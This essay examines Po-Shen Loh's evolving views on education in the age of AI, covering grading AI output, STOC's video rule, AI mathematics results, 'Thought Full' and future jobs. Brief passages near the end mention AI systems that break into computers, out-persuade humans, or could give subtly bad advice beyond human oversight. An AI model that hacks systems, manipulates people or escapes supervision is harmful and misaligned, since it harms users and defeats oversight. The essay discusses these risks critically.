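Loh's advice to learn to grade predates the Olympiad result, so it was not a retreat in response to it. Coconote's *Lecture by Po-Shen Loh* (2024), a set of notes dated 16 July 2024, includes "learn to grade homework", and Coconote's *The Future of Education and the Role of AI by Po-Shen Loh* (2024), from the next day, connects it with checking the accuracy of ChatGPT's output. Google DeepMind announced the Olympiad result more than a week later. So Loh first recommended grading when the typical chatbot made mistakes that an educated person could catch. It is harder to say whether people can grade work they could not have produced.

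People can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have found themselves. Finding the factors of 899 takes an idea or some patience, but anyone who can multiply can check that 29 × 31 is right. Loh's fraction problem is harder to check. It is easy to confirm that 4,999/9,999 is less than ½ and larger than the tempting 4,999/10,000. But to confirm that no other allowed fraction is larger, the grader needs either the argument that solves the problem or a program that tries every denominator, so grading that part is about as hard as solving it. A written proof is somewhere in between, since a reader can follow an idea without being able to think of it, but must know enough to notice a gap. OpenAI used three former IMO medallists to grade its Olympiad proofs.

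*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a more demanding test, made up of 50 unpublished research physics problems collected from specialists. A world expert could solve most of them in about a day or less. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, meaning that they extend an existing result with known techniques, so Loh would probably class them as standard for the right expert. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run programs, got 49 of the final answers right at an average cost of under $3 each.

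At first the researchers thought Astra had made several more errors. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer was correct. The experts were able to correct their solutions after the disagreement led them to recheck the problem. But they could grade Astra's answers only by reworking the calculations, which few other people could do.

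The weaker models made errors that a less expert grader might miss. One problem required adapting a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four, and two of the models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. The formulas were genuine and came from the right paper, so a reader who did not know the subject would have had no reason to suspect them. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), which tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, found that models could also reach correct answers through reasoning that did not justify them.

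Machines are learning to grade as well. AlphaProof improved because Lean could mark its attempts automatically. Sheryl Hsu, one of the OpenAI researchers, told Scientific American that being able to grade outputs that have no single right answer had contributed a lot to the 2025 result. If Loh means that AI will leave grading to people, he is again predicting what machines cannot do, and this prediction may prove wrong as quickly as the one about invention.

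Chandra and colleagues see more room for people earlier in the work, in choosing what to calculate. In their experience, AI agents asked to propose new problems dwell on details a physicist would find uninteresting, and are poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with a simpler one that is equally interesting. They acknowledge that they have not measured this. They also conclude that some of their problems are no longer suitable as a doctoral student's first research project, unless everyone understands that the purpose is to work through the problem and not to get the result. Loh makes the same point when he talks about driving the mile.

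Theoretical computer scientists have had to decide how much understanding should matter when AI can supply the result. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the conference, one of the field's leading venues, changed its rules for 2027 because AI lets authors make progress on important problems without understanding them. Each paper now needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author, visible on screen, explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk, and reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

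The rule treats understanding a proof as a separate requirement from producing a correct one. This fits Loh's view well, and his LIVE instructors, who practise explaining mathematics on camera, would be good at making the videos. The organisers also had practical reasons for the rule, since they did not want speakers who could not answer basic questions and they feared receiving too many papers. STOC received 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years, despite a limit of five per author. Reviewers may use AI to help check submissions, but not to replace their own judgment. Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that AI can improve the speed and quality of reviewing. After the conference announces its decisions in February 2027, it will be clearer whether the videos separate authors who understand their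 papers from those who don't.

There is only slight evidence that schools can directly teach students to grade AI. Kentz (2026), in *Want Students to Think With AI?*, describes a four-week pilot with 21 students in Switzerland. The students compared strong and weak conversations with AI, helped write a marking scheme, and then received marks for their own conversations, including how critically they responded to the AI's suggestions. Afterwards, 18 said their approach had changed. Four had become less confident that they could judge the AI's accuracy, which Kentz counts as healthy. The pilot had no control group and relied mostly on what students said about themselves.

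### Partial stories and dependence

Loh's remaining reasons concern trust. He argues that an answer can mislead without containing an error. AI will be "so good at looking complete", he told EO, that people may think they have the whole story on a controversial matter when they have only part of it. He also worries that because a handful of companies supply the AI everyone consults, four or five outlooks could replace billions. To guard against this, he follows right-leaning posts on X and left-leaning ones on Facebook, and treats both as incomplete.

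The worry is reasonable, but it is a weak argument for training in problem-solving. Logic can expose a contradiction in a text, but a reader needs prior knowledge or another source to discover that the writer left out a relevant fact. Loh's remedy is to read more widely, which doesn't require experience with Olympiad problems.

Loh's other reason for learning to think is to avoid depending on AI. Milton Academy reports that he asked why anyone should still learn if AI can do everything. He answered that people who don't will have "a very smart thing with an agenda" that might not match their own. Unlike the prediction about invention, this argument becomes more pressing as AI improves. The school's calendar entry, *Future of AI with Po-Shen Loh* (2025), dates his evening talk there to 4 February 2025, six months before the EO interview.

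People already depend on doctors and mechanics whose work they cannot check, and they rely on second opinions, professional rules and the threat of a lawsuit for protection. Some ability to think still helps, because it is easier to notice that advice doesn't serve one's aims than to produce better advice. A passenger who could not have planned the route can tell that the taxi is heading away from the airport. But this ability protects people least in the case that worries Loh most, a system that surpasses them in creativity. Such a system could give bad advice that looks good at every step, and a person trained on unfamiliar problems might be no better than anyone else at recognizing it as bad. Protection would then have to come partly from other people and from independent checks on the system.

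## 2026: thinking joined to care for other people

In 2023 Loh was looking for a word that would join thinking to kindness, and by 2026 he had settled on "Thought Full," his term for people who enjoy both understanding things through their own thought and delighting others. His advice in 2023 was to get good at something machines could not do, but he now expects AI to take over most of what people are good at and talks mainly about what sort of person to be.

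### What Thought Full means

Loh sets out the philosophy in *Thought + Full*, a page of notes on his website where he also promises a book. He writes that there is "no future for human cogs in a machine", or for "transactional takers who care only for themselves". He thinks communities of thoughtful givers will thrive because wanting to be useful to others keeps people learning.

The warning about cogs comes from his 2023 talks. He still complains, in YesPress' *The Substitute Teacher Who Saw the Future*, that the standard curriculum only makes sure students can do standard problems. In a November interview by Liu (2026), *四次带队夺得奥赛团体冠军，这位数学家如何看待AI冲击？*, he said too many people waste their time trying to show they are a better "machine". People who do this now compete with AI as well.

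The warning about takers is harder to reconcile with his earlier advice. In 2023 he recommended creating value partly because a person's income comes from other people. A parent who hears that caring is the last safe career may decide that the child should appear caring, which is the attitude Loh condemns. A group of givers may do well together, but a taker who gets in can do better than any of them, so the group has to keep takers out. Loh told Liu that exams can hardly measure altruism and that he relies on interviews and long acquaintance to select people for his teaching programme. Liu doubts that this will work on a large scale, and interviews become easier to game once admission is worth something.

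The thinking half of the philosophy comes from Loh's experience of teaching tens of thousands of children in person. He concluded that whether children become good at mathematics and science depends most on whether they like thinking deeply. He may be right, but children also come to like what they are already good at, and a teacher can't tell from watching a class which came first.

Loh wants thinking and care for others to correct each other. When a government official described a special AI programme for top mathematics and science students, Loh advised choosing those who were also great at the humanities, "lest they create an abomination". He also wants people who love thinking to keep a well-meaning community out of groupthink. He adds that human affairs are too imprecise for anyone to prove that one approach is best, and contrasts this humility with effective altruism, a movement that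 tries to find the best ways to do good through evidence and argument. Many effective altruists would reply that they worry a great deal about uncertainty.

Loh also warns about isolation. Carnegie Mellon University's summary of his July podcast, *A New Equation* (2026), compares the future he fears to the film *Wall-E*, in which people sit in floating chairs and watch screens while machines look after them. In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius argues more specifically that a flattering chatbot that never causes grief and can be switched off at will does not prepare a young person for friendship with people. Her argument is much like Loh's exercise argument, applied to friendship instead of essays. It is plausible but needs evidence from studies that follow young people over several years.

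### AI mathematics in 2026

By August 2025, Loh had given up the claim that machines cannot invent, and the next year's results gave little reason to return to it. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their systems had scored full marks at that year's IMO, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). The best systems had solved five of the six problems a year earlier.

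The research results matter more, because nobody had known the answers. OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn around. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

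*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), published by *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, reported that on 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page solution to the problem, signed by Claude. The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules for turning vectors into other vectors. In a space with finitely many dimensions and complex coordinates, every such operator keeps some line in place, meaning that it sends each vector on the line to a vector on the same line. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every operator on a Hilbert space, which can have infinitely many dimensions, keeps some closed subspace in place, other than zero and the whole space. Claude's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that keeps no such subspace in place.

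Such a counterexample is a good test of what Loh said in 2023, since a machine that only repeats known things could not produce an object that nobody has described. The model surely used known techniques to build it, but so would a person. Amit Sahai, a computer scientist who has worked with such systems, writes that they are "already producing beautiful new ideas" and doing far more than impressive calculations. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) expects researchers to learn how it feels to be unable to keep up, as many of his fellow undergraduates did before they gave up mathematics.

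These results refute the second step of Loh's argument, that AI cannot invent and that people will therefore stay useful on non-standard problems. They strengthen the first step, that AI will take over standard problems. Schools may still have good reasons to teach students to invent, but they can't promise that the skill will be scarce. The argument now depends much more than it did in 2023 on its last step, about understanding other people and removing their difficulties.

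Loh was not surprised by the Riemann proof. He told Liu that AI's silver-medal score in 2024 had already shown him that it could go beyond what people had thought of, and that he had only been waiting for such a proof. He downloaded this one at once but did not read it line by line. He was inclined to believe it because other mathematicians had put a lot of computation into checking it. The proof is in Lean, but Loh pointed out that the computer checking it could have a faulty chip, like Intel's Pentium in 1994, which got some divisions wrong. Although Loh tells everyone to learn to grade, he relied largely on other people's grading here. That was sensible, and most people will have to do the same with most of what AI produces.

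### Proofs without understanding

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, and Tanya Klowden, who studies art, had already considered in March where this would leave human thought. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) wrote that a completely autonomous AI still could not resolve deep conjectures, though they warned that events might overtake what they wrote. OpenAI's unit distance result followed in May. Klowden and Tao also estimated that putting a proof into a formal language takes five to ten times as long as writing it normally, but OpenAI had its local smoothing proof in Lean the day after finding it.

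Their main argument has held up better. Until recently, anyone who saw a proof or a painting could assume that a person had done the thinking behind it. AI can now produce the work without that thinking, so the usual signs of quality are less reliable. Experienced mathematicians rely on what Klowden and Tao call the "smell" of an argument, an early impression of whether it has a clear strategy and gives any insight. AI-generated proofs can look flawless and still contain elementary mistakes. Formal checking catches the mistakes, but a reader may still not understand why the theorem is true.

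In Xinhua's *Acclaimed mathematician stresses human understanding of math in AI era* (2026), Peter Sarnak, a number theorist at Princeton, called the Riemann hypothesis "verified" rather than "proven", because he counts something as a theorem only if people can "understand it and explain it and put it in a lecture". This dispute is about what mathematics is for and doesn't affect whether the hypothesis is true.

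Loh has asked mathematicians more bluntly why society should pay them to think about such problems. He told Liu that they can no longer answer that they are cleverer than everyone else, since AI may be cleverer still. Cohn (2026) gives a better answer in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, arguing that people cannot work out what they need to ask if they lack crucial understanding. In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, Campante (2026) likewise expects experts who can figure out what AI has done to become more valuable, even as AI erodes other parts of their expertise.

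Both answers are strong as long as AI explains its results badly. If it learns to explain them well and to suggest the next question, mathematicians will need a reason that doesn't depend on being better than AI at anything. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) tries to supply one by asking what mathematicians want to happen to mathematics instead of what will happen to it. People can decide which mathematics they care about even if a machine would choose more cleverly, much as they can decide what music to play.

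### Mathematics as a sandbox

In the Carnegie Mellon University podcast, Loh describes mathematics as a "sandbox", a rare place where students can try out their own ideas without real-world consequences if they are wrong.

Suppose a student notices that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime when *n* is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and guesses that it always is. The guess holds up to *n* = 39. But at *n* = 40 the expression is 40 × 41 + 41, which is 41², so the guess is false. The student has learned that forty successes in a row don't prove a rule, without needing a teacher to judge the idea and without harming anyone. Testing an idea about medicine or money this way could do real harm.

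The sandbox argument applies however capable AI becomes, but it requires students to work without AI for a while, because a chatbot would immediately give them the counterexample. Sarnak told Xinhua that students who turn to AI after being stuck for 20 seconds never develop real intuition, and he wants blackboard lectures and handwritten exams through the undergraduate years.

The argument's weakness is that mathematics is an unusual place to practise thinking, because a wrong idea can be refuted completely. In most human affairs, the evidence is mixed and people argue about what it means. Loh acknowledges this when he asks for humility about imprecise systems. Mathematics can teach a child to come up with ideas and drop bad ones, but it can't teach how to judge an idea that nobody can test cleanly. Programming and strategy games also have much the same advantages, so the argument supports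 doing mathematics without showing that it is better than everything else.

### The end of the "stable life"

Loh's forecast about work in 2026 is bleak at first. YesPress quotes him wishing "good luck" to everyone who wanted a stable life, because AI is going to take that. He doesn't think manual trades are safe either. Hyundai, the Korean carmaker, bought the robotics company Boston Dynamics, and Loh is sure it wants the robots for its factories, "Not for dancing." This is a reasonable inference about car plants, but the purchase is weaker evidence about plumbers, who work in a different place every day, often in cramped spaces.

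He expects opportunity to pass instead through networks of people who trust each other. These networks would start with teenagers who teach younger students in pairs, as they do at LIVE. Loh wants to recruit teenagers from anywhere in the world who care about people and can think on their feet with unfamiliar problems. Partners would also meet in person, perhaps in Paris. Loh says that remote work functions well and that the only difficulty is knowing whom to hire. If one of these teenagers starts a company in the United States or Korea years later and needs someone reliable, they would already know a brilliant person in Rwanda or Ethiopia from months of teaching together. "I anticipate that they might call up the person that they know," he says.

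Differences in pay make the call worthwhile. Suppose a job pays $100,000 in the founder's country and the partner could earn $10,000 at home. If they agree on the midpoint, $55,000, the founder saves $45,000 and the partner earns five and a half times as much as at home.

Loh is right that an employer can't easily judge a stranger on another continent. Months of shared work reveal things that a certificate doesn't. He also wants to reach people whom employers overlook. He says one of the best classes he has ever taught was a group of fourth-graders in a poor part of rural South Carolina who had no phones and debated ideas for twenty minutes.

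But the plan depends on remote work, which is among the easiest work for AI to take over because it is mostly done on a computer. If software can do the job for $5,000, the founder has no difference to split. The partner would have to offer something else, such as sound judgment about a local market or a willingness to take responsibility. Hiring through networks also leaves people out. Well-connected families have always found jobs for their children this way, and a network of Loh's former teachers would help only those who passed the interview. It is too early to say whether the hiring will happen, because LIVE began at the end of 2021 and its first teachers are still in their early twenties.

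### Can people tell who cares?

The networks are based on Loh's belief that people can recognise care in each other. He told YesPress that people are special because some of them care whether humanity still exists, and "you can read it from their eyes", whereas a robot's eyes could never give that confidence.

People are worse at this than he supposes. In a 2006 review of lie-detection experiments, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people judged correctly only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Machines also don't need eyes to win people over. Pat Pataranutaporn said on a podcast from Northwestern University's Ryan Institute that it takes little for users to believe there is a person behind the screen. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective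 as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

AI also does well when people rate its empathy. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues took patients' questions from Reddit and asked health professionals to compare ChatGPT's answers with doctors' answers. The health professionals rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, and fewer than 5% of the doctors'. The comparison favors ChatGPT because the doctors were answering strangers briefly in their spare time, but many real patients get brief answers too.

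Loh's defenders can reply that sounding caring is different from caring, and that people want real care. A 2025 study by Matan Rubin and colleagues offers evidence that they do. Participants received sympathetic replies written by AI, and those who were told that a person had written them felt more supported. This supports Loh about what people want. But because these participants were responding to care that no person had given, the study also counts against him on whether people can recognise real care.

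Trust between co-teachers rests on better evidence than trust based on the look in someone's eyes. A partner who covers for a colleague, admits a mistake in front of the class and turns up every week for a year has given evidence that is hard to fake. A friend's attention matters partly because the friend could have spent the evening elsewhere, whereas a chatbot gives up nothing by answering. That difference remains however well machines imitate kindness. It will probably support some paid work in fields such as teaching and nursing, but someone who needs a tax return filed may not mind whether anyone cares.

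### More jobs than people

In September, Loh (2026) ended *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* with the far more cheerful prediction that AI will create more jobs than there are people to fill them. OpenAI had announced a solution to one version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and thousands of mathematicians had signed declarations on protecting their field. Some economists were unsympathetic, and Joshua Gans called it "a loss of control from incumbents in a scientific field". Loh wrote that a proof with a small hole is not a proof but "a poof", so he took such objections seriously in his reply.

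He wants every profession to publicly adopt the axiom "We (humans) should help humanity flourish." He observes that no species has ever left decisions about its own future to a much less capable one, and concludes that people must not let AI take over the decisions. Loh also argues on his website that older software followed instructions people had written, whereas nobody can fully read what goes on inside a modern AI system, and some systems already break into computers. He therefore wants a human expert in charge at every point where AI controls something important, from banking to drinking water. Because there are far more of these points than experts, he argues that AI companies will have to slow down, or disasters will force them to.

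The observation about species is weak evidence, because humans are the only clear example of a species so far ahead of the rest. Loh fairly quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, who said the only good example of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent is a baby controlling its mother. The observation also creates a problem for Loh's own remedy. If the less capable never stay in control, an expert at a water plant who supervises a much more capable system is attempting something unprecedented. Slowing AI down then has to come first, while experts can still follow what it does.

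The forecast also wrongly assumes that companies will pay for the workers who are needed. A company that leaves the supervisor's post empty saves a salary until something goes wrong, and even then someone else may suffer the damage. Loh makes his conclusion conditional on an industry committing to the axiom, but companies can easily sign a declaration without filling the posts, and it would probably take laws or insurers to make them do so. The economist Ben Jones is similarly hopeful but doesn't rely on an axiom. He argues in Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* that automation always leaves bottlenecks that only people can clear, and that these can provide well-paid work. His argument relies on history, so it depends on AI behaving like earlier machines.

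Loh's essay *Math after AI* (2026) gives education a better purpose than his 2023 talks did. Without predicting a shortage of workers, he argues that if people are to keep control of their destiny, an educated society will matter more as AI systems become more powerful.

### Susskind on future-proofing

Daniel Susskind, an economist who studies technology and work, thinks it is a mistake even to look for skills that AI will not acquire. Susskind (2026), in *Education*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, uses coding as his example. In 2014 England became the first country to require schools to teach coding to children from the age of five, and ministers said it would equip them for the 21st century. Other countries followed. But coding turned out to be one of the things AI did best, and by January 2026 Anthropic reported that its coding assistant, Claude Code, had written 90% of its own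 code. Susskind thinks nobody knows enough to choose the right skill, and that schools should prepare people for this uncertainty instead of trying to resolve it.

Loh's 2023 advice is a clear example of what Susskind criticises, and one organiser advertised his talk as *Future-Proofing Our Children*. Coding was the recommended skill for about a decade, while invention held that place for sixteen months, from GPT-4's release to the silver-medal result.

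The Thought Full disposition is easier to defend, because a curious child can learn whatever turns out to be useful without anyone having to guess it in advance. But Loh also predicts that people will want to hire those who care about others, which is another guess about what work will be left for humans.

Susskind still considers education the best response for now. He thinks the main problem for some time will be that people lack the skills for the jobs that exist, rather than that there are too few jobs. He would have schools return to basics such as literacy and numeracy, and teach students to use AI critically. If there are eventually too few jobs, better education, whether in coding or in kindness and curiosity, will change who gets them but not how many there are.
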